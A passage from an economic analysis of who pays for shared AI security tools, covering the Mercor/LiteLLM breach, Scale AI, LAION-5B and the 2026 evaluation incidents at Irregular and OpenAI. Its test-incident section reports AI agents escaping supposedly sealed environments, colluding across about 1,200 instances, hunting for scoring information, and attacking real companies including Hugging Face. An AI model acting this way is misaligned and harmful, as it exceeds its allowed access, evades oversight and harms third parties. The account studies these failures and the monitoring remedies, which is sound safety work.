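| Isolated SL5 site for one lab | Perhaps a few labs and governments | Designs and prototypes |

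The top and bottom rows fit the prediction. Hospitals and banks want confidential computing for their own records, so cloud providers have plenty of other buyers and would have built it even if there were no AI labs. An SL5 site built around one lab's models has hardly any other buyers, and nobody has announced a finished one.

The loader fits the theory less easily, because it serves a single lab and Anthropic still paid to develop it. But Anthropic built it in-house and keeps the whole benefit, so a supplier has little to bargain over. Hold-up would become a problem only if the loader needed features from a cloud provider that no other customer wanted.

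NVIDIA could sell tamper-resistant chips to every customer, yet the gap in protection remains, so hold-up between a lab and its supplier cannot be the main cause. Few customers expect a hostile state to get physical access to their machines, so the market is small. Nevo gives another reason for the gap, which is that the American government has held back some of its own anti-tampering technology because it is sensitive. He wants agencies to license or release more of it.

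Nevo gives two reasons why the market falls short, harm to outsiders and competition, and does not mention hold-up. A company whose model a foreign state has secretly altered may lose no profit in peacetime. A lab that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't falls behind them. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising SL4. If either explanation is right, even a lab that owns its data centre and needs nobody's permission will spend too little.

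In 2026 Anthropic built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security. This is a partial test because no supplier could demand a higher price. In May it postponed the work from mid-May to the end of September to free people for more ordinary security improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. When it reported on the prototype in October, most of the effort had gone into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had forgone matching physical security controls "in favor of other work". At least in this case, the constraints were staff time and the slower pace of research. Anthropic still plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

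Hold-up could still occur in the rented sites themselves, where negotiations over security are private. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company, but no current employee of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or NVIDIA. This is only a faint hint of hold-up, because the list is provisional and includes only people who wanted a mention, and the Task Force says that chip makers did take part. Amazon is active elsewhere, with one of its engineers on the programme of a July workshop on AI data centres at the American standards institute, NIST (2026).

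A common standard could do more for the bottom row of the table than any single contract. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards don't adequately cover protecting the copies of a model that a lab saves during training, and rarely require enough shielding outside classified sites. A cloud provider that exceeds these standards for one lab cannot count on the next customer to pay the extra cost. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links it to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The SL5 draft adds to an existing NIST catalogue of controls, so providers that already follow the catalogue would have less to build from scratch.

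If several labs and a government agency wanted the same enclave, its builder could sell to another customer when one of them pushed for a low price. In the $12 million example, the provider was willing to build once a second customer valued the tool at just a fifth of what the lab did. Government demand for secure sites to run finished models might reach that threshold. It would help much less with training sites, where the lab's need to change its software and move data constantly makes each design more specific to that lab.

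## Training-data suppliers: Mercor, Scale AI and LAION-5B

Labs buy training data from companies much smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, and they download some free from non-profit projects. Mercor, one of the largest contractors, was founded in 2023 and recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce examples for AI models to learn from. A contractor like this holds its workers' personal records and may also know what each lab is trying to teach its next model.

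### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is a free library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models from different companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions of it on PyPI, the public site for Python software. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief wrote that the files stayed up for about 40 minutes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The added code collected passwords and access keys from any machine that installed either version. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that researchers had linked the attack to a hacking group called TeamPCP, and that Mercor described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected.

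According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected workers, the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. The tampered files were gone on the first day, so any later access must have relied on something the intruder had already stolen or set up.

It is less clear how much the intruder took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed up to four terabytes. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about a complaint against Mercor, breaks down a similar total:

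- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers
- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

The two totals agree, but both may come from the hackers' own claims. Mercor (2026) said in June that only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that one class action covered more than 40,000 people. That is under 1% of five million, so both descriptions could be true.

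The labs worried most about their training methods. The Next Web cited a Wired report that the thieves may have obtained them, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. Mercor said the effect on customers' information was very limited because many customers have the experts work on the customer's own platform. No lab confirmed in these accounts that it had lost training secrets.

Meta reacted most strongly. In *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026), a Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor. Anthropic declined to comment for the article, and OpenAI didn't respond. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* later reported that Meta had ended the work after a security review. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work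 with it, which conflicts with the Teiss report unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

The other labs seem to have stayed. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models. Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The half-year total doesn't show whether sales dipped after March, but any loss of business was small compared with the growth.

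### Who was responsible for checking

LiteLLM's maintainers had to protect their process for publishing new versions. After the attack, they froze releases and rebuilt that process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments and stricter checks. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring service, reported that releases resumed after an audit led by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

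In October attackers got in again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traced the second attack to a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. Its staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. The new tampered version was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon Web Services logins could reach. The audit and the new release process didn't prevent this, because nobody had finished the routine task of cancelling the key, and that kind of attention is hard to buy by contract.

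Mercor had to check the software it installed and limit the access a stolen password could give. It listed the steps it had taken since the breach, including audits of all outside software, regular changes of access keys, tests by independent researchers and round-the-clock monitoring. It didn't say how much of this it had done before March, and gave no budget for it.

Mercor also had a supplier called Delve, which sells software that helps companies obtain security certificates. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* describes a proposed class action accusing Mercor, Delve and LiteLLM of negligence. Bindley counted at least seven class actions by late April, and Mercor disputes the claims.

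The labs could have inspected Mercor before sending it work. Mercor's contracts with them are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs had the right to audit its security, or whether they did. The only lab review on record is Meta's, which came after the breach.

### One weak package

The attack on LiteLLM fits the weakest-link case. If a company uses 200 outside packages, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of carrying an attack, the chance that at least one does in a given year is about 18%. Better security at one package barely lowers that figure, so one maintainer's spending does little for the company unless the other 199 spend too.

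Mercor would have avoided the tampered versions if it had waited a day before installing any new release. Waiting is inexpensive, although it delays urgent repairs. It works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime, so a company that waits is free-riding on their work. Several funds now pay for open-source security in general, which spreads the cost of that checking more widely.

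Free-riding among the labs is a more likely explanation for the weakness at Mercor than hold-up. If OpenAI had paid Mercor to improve its monitoring, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have benefited without paying. Hold-up doesn't explain it well because round-the-clock monitoring protects every customer's data, so Mercor would not lose the investment if one lab left.

Mercor could avoid this by including security in the price it charges everyone. A 1% surcharge on its sales to foundation-model companies would have raised about $5.6 million in the first half of 2026. That would be more than 1% of what Mercor keeps, since it passes much of its revenue on to the experts. The labs would also need a way to check that the money had improved security, and a certificate may be poor evidence of that.

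Labs can also reduce their need for a shared tool by having the experts work on the lab's own platform. If Mercor's account is right, this kept the intruder from getting most customer information. It did not protect the experts' interviews and identity documents, which stayed with Mercor. The experts probably had the least say over security, though they had the most to lose if it was weak. Most of Mercor's large customers appear to have stayed after the breach, so the lawsuits may give Mercor a stronger reason to protect the experts than its customers have.

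### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Before Mercor's rapid growth, several large labs bought data from Scale AI, a company founded in 2016 that employed many people to label text and images. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's advanced models. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) described concern that Meta might see how its rivals were developing their models, and cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Google planned to stop working with Scale.

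OpenAI gave a different reason for leaving Scale. Its spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, that OpenAI had been winding down the work before Meta's purchase, and that it needed more specialised expertise. But just after the deal, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that OpenAI meant to keep working with Scale. The purchase may therefore have sped up a departure already under way.

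Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that customers leaving Scale might partly explain the increase. Both figures include the share of customer payments that goes to Mercor's experts.

A change of owner affects shared safety tools differently from ordinary hold-up. A lab and a data supplier could avoid hold-up over the earlier $12 million tool by agreeing beforehand to split its cost and its $20 million value equally. The lab would then pay $6 million for $10 million of value, a gain of $4 million.

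Suppose there is a chance *q* that a competitor buys into the supplier and the lab leaves, getting no value from the tool. The lab's expected gain in millions of dollars is 10(1 − *q*) − 6, which is negative once *q* exceeds 40%. If the competitor would also learn secrets worth $10 million to the lab, the expected gain is 4 − 20*q*, and the lab refuses once *q* exceeds 20%. If the secrets are worth $100 million, the lab refuses even when *q* is 4%.

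A contract could refund the lab's $6 million if a competitor bought a large stake. With secrets worth $10 million, the expected gain would then be 4 − 14*q* million dollars, so the lab would accept up to about a 29% risk of such a purchase. The refund wouldn't recover the secrets, so it helps less the more valuable they are. Scale's contracts with the labs, its security budget and any terms covering a change of ownership are not public.

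To use records that trace each item of training data to its origin, a lab has to tell the supplier which sources it distrusts and perhaps which items its filters reject. A rival could learn a good deal about the lab's training from that information. If no rival owns the supplier, the lab might still share the information under a contract that limits who can read it.

The stake increased Meta's own incentive to pay for safety tools. If Meta built the same tool and bargained with Scale afterwards, its 49% stake would raise its return from $10 million to $14.9 million, which is more than the tool would cost. A stake in a supplier can therefore make safety spending worthwhile for the lab that holds it while discouraging every other lab that uses the supplier. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI poses less of this problem because Microsoft bought into a lab rather than a contractor that its rivals relied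 on.

Scale's case is only indirect evidence about safety, because no public account describes a lab abandoning a joint safety tool there. A more relevant case is Virtue AI, a start-up that sold automated attacks for testing AI systems and filters for systems already in use. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, it had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and NIST. Meta hired its founders and other staff in June 2026 and let them go about four months later. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". Meta cited differences in working style.

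The companies did not disclose the terms, and it isn't known whether Anthropic and OpenAI were still using Virtue AI's tools when its staff joined Meta. If they were, they may have lost the engineers who knew how the tools fitted their systems. Those engineers have since left Meta.

Rivals can also learn a supplier's secrets without buying the company. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other files to a personal account while in contact with Mercor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). A lab that shares a detection method with a contractor faces the same risk, because an employee who changes jobs could take the method to a rival.

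### LAION-5B and the cost of a clean dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in March 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion web links to images, each with a caption. Anyone can download the dataset, so nobody needs to spy to get it. Its sponsors included Stability AI and Hugging Face, a hosting site that suffered an intrusion in 2026. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, on part of the list.

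In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse material. Thiel used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for comparing an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, and then searched for similar pictures. Outside child-protection bodies confirmed about 1,000 of the entries. In 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had already described pornographic and violent images in LAION-400M, a smaller dataset from the same project.

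LAION withdrew its datasets within days. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking its entries against lists from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, or about one in 2.6 million, and many of them were probably already dead. Someone who checked a million random entries by hand would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding even one, so users could hardly have found the problem without the lists.

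No budget for the cleaned release is public, and no lab is publicly known to have paid for the work. LAION did the matching with help from its partners, who had spent years compiling the lists. Grants supported the Stanford observatory that found the material. In June 2024 Stanford said that the observatory's founding grants would soon run out, but that its child-safety work would continue.

Many developers benefited from a cleaner dataset, and LAION could not charge them for it, which looks like free-riding. PhotoDNA had existed since 2009 and anyone could get the data, yet almost 21 months passed between the dataset's release and Thiel's report, so that delay is better evidence of underfunding than anything public about Mercor or Scale.

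Lack of money was only one of the reasons. LAION had run its own filters, which missed this material. Child-protection bodies also restrict access to their lists. Downloading suspect images is legally risky, even to check them, and the dataset included most images only as links to other people's sites. Even a well-funded lab would have needed the cooperation of a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

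Each lab could have screened its own copy instead, but then each would have paid for the same search. Developers with an old copy can avoid that expense by comparing it with Re-LAION-5B and deleting whatever the new version leaves out. LAION cannot make them do this, and cleaning the dataset doesn't change models they have already trained.

### Who pays for shared screening tools

| Tool | What it contributes | Main source of money |
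|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | Fingerprints that still match after small changes to an image | Microsoft, which gives it free to approved organizations |
| Lists from the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | Fingerprints of known abuse images | Mainly federal grants, with private donations |
| Internet Watch Foundation lists | Fingerprints and web addresses | Mainly fees from member companies |
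| Project Arachnid, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection | Automated search for known images on the web | The Canadian government and donors |
| Safer, from the non-profit Thorn | Matching software and classifiers that look for new images | Donations and sales to companies |

Most of these tools were first built to police websites and file-sharing services. Governments, charities and internet companies had already paid for much of what AI labs now need, which lowers the cost of screening training data. None of the organizations is known to publish a separate figure for that use. The lists catch only images that an analyst has already identified. Finding new images takes a classifier, and few bodies may lawfully hold the images needed to train it.

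In April 2024, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI joined a pledge organized by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. They promised to source training data responsibly and to remove child sexual abuse material from it. The pledge does not require them to contribute to a common fund, so each company decides how much to spend on cleaning its own data.

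The Internet Watch Foundation comes closest to preventing free-riding, because companies normally have to join and pay to use its lists. The lists must stay private anyway, since publishing them would help people find the material. But an open project with little income is least able to afford a fee, and many developers may build on its data. LAION got access through a partnership. Companies that depend on open datasets would have good reason to pay for the next project's access.

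## Test environments: the Irregular and Hugging Face incidents of 2026

Before releasing a model, a lab usually tests how well the model can break into computer systems, because the result helps determine which safeguards it needs. Labs do some of this testing themselves and hire contractors for the rest. Anthropic (2026) wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it hires outside testers because they offer more varied environments than it could build alone and because they assess its models independently.

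One of these contractors is Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that used the name Pattern Labs when it wrote about confidential computing with Anthropic. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. In the summer of 2026, all three disclosed that their models had attacked real targets from Irregular's test environments. OpenAI itself was running the test in that summer's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

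### Why a sealed test needs both companies

In a typical test, which engineers call capture the flag, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. The contractor builds the machines, the fictional target and the network around them. The lab supplies the model and switches off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the model can do without them.

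When the filters are off, outsiders depend mainly on the test environment's isolation for protection. The contractor controls which connections are open, while the lab controls what it tells the model and how closely it watches the results. A lab that believes the network is closed may give the model instructions that are dangerous on an open one.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The lab and the contractor therefore have to agree on which connections each test allows, and they have little time to do it. Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations before a release and delivers the results within 48 to 72 hours. An extra day of checks would take a third to a half of that time.

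### The open connection in Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, all involving an environment run by Irregular:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
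- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, the site behind the LiteLLM attack. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but the machines did. It blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and wrote that neither company had known of the fault. It also listed precautions that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the test. Irregular also described the internet access as unintentional, and attributed the matching company name to human error.

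Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each of the three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same contractor had built that test. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

On 4 August, OpenAI reported its own incident at Irregular. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes OpenAI as blaming a "testing environment misconfiguration" by Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson told BBC News that Meta's incident was the "exact same" issue. Irregular later said that a few customers were affected but didn't name them. Its website lists Google as a customer, but that alone doesn't connect a Google model to the fault.

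| Disclosure | Model | Who ran the environment | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July | An unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The models got out through unknown software flaws |
| Anthropic, from 30 July | Four versions of Claude | Irregular | Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies |
| OpenAI, 4 August | OpenAI models | Irregular | OpenAI blames Irregular's configuration |
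| Meta, August | A Meta model | Irregular | Irregular says it was the fault Anthropic had disclosed |
| British AI Security Institute, 4 August | Claude Mythos 5 | The institute | The testers had given the model internet access on purpose |

Anthropic first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew part of that judgement, because the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Better training can therefore partly replace a sealed environment, and the lab can pay for it without a contractor's help. But a 30% failure rate is far too high to rely on training alone, and Anthropic still believes that a properly closed network would have prevented all four incidents.

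### One tester for several labs

A fault at a contractor that serves several labs can affect all of them, and so does the repair. After working with one customer, Irregular disabled the affected test for everyone. This is the reverse of the weakest-link case, because one careful lab is enough to protect the others.

It also gives each lab a reason to leave the checking to another. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a check costs a lab 1, a fault left in place costs each lab 2, and one check is enough to find the fault and get it fixed. A lab that is the contractor's only customer will always check. If three labs use the contractor, decide separately and behave alike, a lab is indifferent between checking and skipping only when there is a 50% chance that both others skip. Each lab then skips the check about 71% of the time,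 and there is a 35% chance that nobody checks.

That chance falls quickly as checking gets cheaper. If the check costs a twentieth of what each lab would lose, the chance that nobody checks is only about 1%. Confirming that a test machine cannot reach the internet probably costs little, and Anthropic found its first three incidents within two days of starting to look. Free-riding therefore doesn't explain well why at least two companies missed the fault from January to July. More likely, Anthropic and Irregular each thought the network was set up as intended, so neither saw much to gain from checking.

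Some checks do cost more. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic first counted six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Ordinary security software is little help because a test of hacking skill consists largely of actions that the software would flag. Someone has to build monitors that can distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, and several labs could use them.

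In a September letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the United States Congress, asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He wrote that Anthropic's reply to his August question had not addressed whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

The hold-up problem explains little here, because Irregular could have spread the cost of better monitoring over several clients. It had also raised $80 million in September 2025, so it wasn't obviously short of cash. Its first planned remedy, writing down each test's set-up and assumptions with the customer, is inexpensive and would have exposed the disagreement over internet access.

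### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was one of its customers, but Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to assess several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release.

OpenAI's environment had no direct internet connection, but the models, working as agents that could carry out long tasks on their own, could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI ran that service on its own machines with software from another company, JFrog. The agents found previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software and used them to reach the internet.

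OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

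The agents appear to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they did not consider this enough because they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

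OpenAI had earlier warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the package service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it with tighter access, and testing resumed on 7 July.

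OpenAI had also already paid for monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident. OpenAI needed no partner's consent to run the monitors on its own tests, so hold-up cannot explain why it didn't.

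The benchmark, ExploitGym, was also a shared tool with a weakness. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents had impossible tasks, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. Removing such tasks once would help every lab that uses the benchmark, but no lab would get the whole benefit. OpenAI could have started by checking the tasks its models had never solved.

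### Who bore the costs

Hugging Face paid for at least part of its own response and had no contract that would have let it charge OpenAI for the risk in advance. It reconstructed the attack with open-source models, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that outside forensic specialists helped. It reportedly used a Chinese model because American ones refused to answer its forensic questions. Fortune (2026) linked the refusals to Anthropic's models.

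If so, one lab's safeguards made it harder for a company to investigate damage caused by another lab's test. A filter that blocks questions about attacks also blocks defenders investigating one, unless the lab can recognize them. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had given Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users and was helping with the investigation, but didn't mention payment.

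The companies that Claude attacked from Irregular's environments were in a similar position. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the first three, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They then had to find out what had happened and fix it, with Anthropic's help. Neither Anthropic's first account nor Irregular's mentions compensation.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, so it presumably paid for the staff time itself. OpenAI provided free use of its models, which the investigators valued at about $400,000. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their data included about 1,300 transcripts.

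An unpaid investigator still depends on the lab. OpenAI set the scope, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and its plans for repairs. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders. They are in a similar position to a supplier with sunk costs, because access to one lab's transcripts doesn't help them study another's. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish so much detail.

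### What the labs changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI described the response as bringing "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a figure.

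Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) announced that outside testing had resumed under new rules. Anthropic had asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these rules.

| Anthropic's rule for outside testers | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, confirmed before every test | The open connection at Irregular | Little, if the check is automatic |
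| The model tries to escape, under supervision, before the real test | Unknown flaws like those at OpenAI | Skilled staff and time |
| Someone confirms that each task can be solved | Models that look for a way round an impossible task | Expert time for each task |
| Instructions state which systems are off limits | Models that treat any system they can reach as part of the exercise | Almost nothing |
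| Software watches each run and a person can step in | Incidents that go unnoticed for months | Computing power and staff on call |

Anthropic did not say whether these rules are contract terms or whether it pays testers more for following them. If it doesn't pay more, Irregular has to absorb the cost or raise its prices. Both companies have reason to agree on terms, because another incident would damage them both. Irregular can use most of the new checks for other customers, so OpenAI and Meta may benefit from rules that Anthropic wrote. This free-riding is harmless as long as Anthropic still finds the rules worth having.

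The first rule would have prevented Irregular's incidents but not OpenAI's, whose models broke through a network that engineers had tried to close. Guarding against unknown flaws requires several independent barriers and a continual search for weaknesses, which cost much more than checking whether a connection is open.

Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented this as one of the changes that followed the incidents. Anthropic says the effort began in early April, more than three months before it discovered the incidents, and that most teams had met their goals by early summer.

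The reassignment is still one of the few public indications of the size of a lab's security effort. Assuming an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 of them would cost about $19 million. The work was mainly on systems that Anthropic controls, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". This is consistent with labs securing their own systems before the ones they share, although closing the gap in the shared systems would have cost far less than $19 million.

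Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access is much broader than METR had at OpenAI.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In early September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to keep the platform open. Nvidia makes most of the chips labs use to train and run their models, so the purchase gives one of the labs' hardware suppliers ownership of one of their data suppliers.

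Common ownership solves the problem of one company harming another only if the same owner controls both companies. Suppose that better isolation of its tests would cost OpenAI 3, save OpenAI 1 and save Hugging Face 5. OpenAI would not pay for it alone. If OpenAI owned Hugging Face, it would save 6 in total, so it would pay. If Nvidia owned Hugging Face instead, OpenAI would still save only 1 and would not pay.

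Hugging Face could in principle have paid OpenAI between 2 and 5 to improve the isolation, but it didn't know about the test and couldn't have made such a deal with every lab whose models might attack it. Nvidia is better placed because it already has contracts with many labs and could add a duty to keep tests sealed, or to compensate Hugging Face for a breach. It is doubtful that Nvidia would risk its chip sales to a large lab over a security clause, because those sales are worth far more than the damage from one intrusion.

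Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should have a clearer effect on the site's own defences. Many people who download open models from the site run them on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia loses sales if users stop trusting the site. Nvidia therefore has more reason to pay for security than Hugging Face had as an independent company, and much more money to spend on it.

Nvidia's ownership could also make some labs more cautious. Google and Amazon design chips that compete with Nvidia's, and their test data or unreleased models on Hugging Face might reveal something about how those chips perform. The risk is smaller than when Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, because most material on Hugging Face is public and a lab can keep the rest on its own machines. But a lab that withdraws its private data would have less reason to share security information with Hugging Face, including warnings about its own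 agents.

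## Jointly funded safety bodies: who pays and how much

A pooled fund is the standard remedy for free-riding, and AI companies have tried it several times since 2023. Cloud providers belong to most of these bodies, and Nvidia leads one. The most that any AI-specific body is known to have raised is about $12 million.

| Body | Legal form | Who pays | Known cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | Non-profit corporation | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | $2 million a year, then $3 million |
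| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | Grant fund that the Forum now runs | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | About $12 million in total |
| Alpha-Omega, 2022 | Project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit | Microsoft and Google at first, later also Amazon | $5 million at launch |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 2026 | Alliance led by Nvidia | Roughly 35 founding members | No public figure |
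| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Industry body without government oversight | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No public figure |

### Why a voluntary fund rarely gets everyone

In the earlier example, five firms would each gain 4 from a tool that costs 12. Suppose they can join a fund whose members split the bill equally, and that the fund goes ahead only if its members gain overall. Three members would pay 4 each and gain nothing, so the fund wouldn't go ahead. Four members would pay 3 each and gain 1. None of the four wants to leave, because the fund would then collapse and the firm that left would lose its 1. The fifth firm doesn't want to join, because it gains 4 outside the fund and would gain only 1.6 inside. The likely result is that four firms pay for the tool and the fifth uses it for free.

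If the tool cost only 6, two members would be enough to fund it, and the other three would use it without paying. So a cheaper tool has fewer members paying for it. The economist Scott Barrett used similar reasoning in 1994 to explain why only some of the countries that benefit from an environmental treaty join it.

If the fund can keep its tool from outsiders, all five firms join.

### The Frontier Model Forum

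Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to agree on safety practices and exchange information about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's own news list. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025.

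The Forum doesn't publish its membership fee, but a flat $500,000 would fit all the known figures. At that rate, four founders would pay $2 million in total, and six members would pay $3 million. The Forum's tax return for the year to June 2024, reproduced on the data site Siviq, shows that others owed it exactly $500,000 at the end of that year. The Forum's $3 million would have paid for about 72 minutes of Anthropic's computing power in the second quarter of 2026.

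The Forum spent $1.03 million in its first year and kept nearly as much in reserve, probably because it hired its executive director only in October 2023 and its first employee in March 2024. About a fifth of the spending went to legal fees, and the Forum made no grants.

Members contribute more than their dues. Each voting member appoints a director, whom the Forum does not pay, and members' staff serve in the working groups that produce its papers. There is no public figure for the value of that time.

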